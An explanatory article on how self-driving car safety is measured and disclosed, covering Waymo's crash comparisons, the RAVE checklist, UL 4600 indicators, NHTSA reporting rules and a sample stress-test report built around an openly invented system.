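Waymo publishes more safety data than most of its competitors, including its driverless miles by city and comparisons with human drivers. In September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites earlier claims of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. These figures matter because no simulator can measure harm to people on real roads.

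Waymo's crash rates are averages over the roads and weather in which it chooses to drive. A car that enters a closed lane without crashing doesn't affect them. A company's average could keep improving while its cars repeatedly fail in one rare situation, and readers would learn of those failures only from another record.

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published in 2024, gives guidance for such comparisons. A working group from universities, insurance and industry, including Waymo, drew up its fifteen recommendations on the quality of a study, its openness and the interpretation of its results. The main idea is to compare the same kinds of crash on similar roads, and to allow for minor crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police.

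A company that suspends service in storms should also remove storms from the figures for human drivers. The comparison would be fairer, but it would contain no evidence about storms. A study should therefore state how many miles remain in each kind of weather, even if the number for dense fog is close to zero.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It requires the maker to write a safety case and have it assessed independently. It also lists many topics for the maker to consider when identifying hazards, including weather and other limits of the ODD. The standard doesn't prescribe specific road tests or set a pass mark for driving in fog.

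One of its more useful requirements is that makers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold. A hypothetical indicator for construction zones is "fewer than one entry into a closed lane per 10,000 closures encountered". Five entries on one day in Phoenix would have raised an alarm unless the cars had encountered more than 50,000 closures.

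But UL 4600 doesn't require makers to publish the safety case or the indicators. The public may see only a statement that the maker follows the standard, even if an assessor has seen excellent evidence about floods. A maker could publish the claims, the ODD limits and the value of each indicator while keeping its design documents private. The indicators would be especially useful because calculating them requires a denominator, such as closures encountered or miles in heavy rain, which crash files lack.

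### Whether disclosure misleads or rewards under-reporting

One objection to publishing crash counts is that they include events the automated car wasn't responsible for. Marsh (2026) makes this argument to NHTSA on behalf of Robo Shepherd in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*. He calls "crash" a loaded term and gives the example of a stationary vehicle. Readers could easily blame a robotaxi for being hit from behind at a red light.

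NHTSA kept the definition because a broad, objective rule leaves companies less room for their own judgement. This seems right, because companies that could leave out crashes they considered someone else's fault would have a reason to interpret the rule in their own favour. It is better to publish these crashes and say which vehicle struck the other, so that readers can separate them.

A more serious objection is that disclosure can put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more failures than one that waits for complaints, so its cars may look more dangerous. When NHTSA announced the current order, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports warned that the order did not meaningfully address under-reporting (Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*).

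Penalties help to some extent. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Its rule also covers information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, so a company can't avoid reporting an event by ignoring outside accounts of it. But penalties work only for events that the law requires companies to report. An outside auditor could check a random sample of driving logs to estimate how many events a company had missed, and that estimate could be published with the company's count.

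The remaining argument concerns the time that reporting takes. NHTSA estimates that companies across the industry spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the present order, about the working time of ten people. Reporting every near miss could take far longer, and companies would disagree about what counts as one.

A short list of events with clear definitions would avoid most of this problem. For example, companies could report each time a car's wheels cross a line of cones into a closed lane, and each time the car drives into water above a stated depth or blocks an open lane for more than two minutes. Waymo's committee met about the freeway events within a day of the second group in Phoenix and within a day of the group in the Bay Area, so reporting them would have added little work. Companies would also have to report how many closures, floods or storms their cars encountered, because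 otherwise the largest fleet would again look the worst.

### A minimum report for a stress test

A research group or company that runs a stress test can avoid many of these problems because it controls the conditions and knows the number of runs. The report below is for an invented system that encounters closed freeway lanes in fog. The last column cites the work that shows why each field matters.

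| Field | Invented entry | Source for the field |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Example Driver 4.2, one trained copy, with its file identifier | Bulat and colleagues, who found that saved copies of one model behaved differently |
| Sensors | Six cameras, one lidar, three radars; no exact positions from the simulator | Fu and colleagues, whose models used different numbers of camera images |
| ODD, stated before the test | Freeways up to 100 km/h; visibility of at least 100 m; no standing water | Khastgir's ODD classification |
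| Condition | Visibility 120 m, small droplets, 5,000 lux, friction 0.6; matched runs in clear air | Liandrat and colleagues, for visibility and droplets |
| Fairness check | The car needs about 80 m to stop from 100 km/h; cones are in view from 110 m | Li and colleagues, on tests that no vehicle could pass |
| Test files and software | Four scenario files, road map, scoring code, simulator version, fog model for each sensor, steering program | *Comfortably Stuck*, where the steering program changed the scores |
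| Runs | 50 per scenario in each weather, 400 in total | Osikowicz and colleagues, on results that change between identical runs |
| Discarded runs | Six more, in which the vehicle ahead failed to brake as planned | Gu and colleagues, whose added road users did not always do what the scenario required |
| Pass rule | No wheel inside the closed lane or ramp, no collision, no stop in an open lane | Li and colleagues, on the rule that decides a pass or a fail |
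| Refusals | 8 of 200 runs in fog, none in clear air; all inside the stated ODD | Bulat and colleagues, who scored needless stops separately |
| Overlap with training data | Same cone models and one similar lane closure; none of the test roads | Poh and colleagues, on test scenes close to training scenes |
| Results | Every scenario separately, with logs | Myers and Saigol, whose software rescores saved logs |

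The results then need a table of their own. Each figure below is out of 50 runs.

| Scenario | Entered the closure, clear air | Entered the closure, fog | Refused, fog | Stopped in an open lane, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closed by signs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Lane closed by cones | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Same cones, with a vehicle braking ahead | 6 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Same cones, with some missing | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

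There were no collisions in this example, so a report that counted only crashes would have shown a perfect result. Across the four scenarios, the car entered the closed lane in an average of 5% of runs in clear air and 16% in fog. Those averages hide the most important finding, which is that in fog the car entered the closed lane in 38% of runs with a vehicle braking ahead, compared with 8% when the cones were the only hazard. An engineer could recognise this as the kind of problem Waymo described in June, where the software prioritised other hazards over the construction zone.

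Fifty runs per scenario are enough to find a weakness of this size, but not to rule out a small one. The car never entered the closed ramp in clear air, but its true failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 6%. The 95% interval for the 38% figure is about 26% to 52%, and it applies only to that scenario because all 50 runs used the same road and cones.

Stops in open lanes have their own column because developers could reduce the number of entries by making the car stop whenever it saw a cone.

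Readers can estimate what these results mean on the road only if the company also publishes how often its cars encounter each situation. If the cars encountered a closed lane with a vehicle braking ahead in such fog ten times a month, the results would imply about four entries a month, provided that the simulated closures resembled the real ones.
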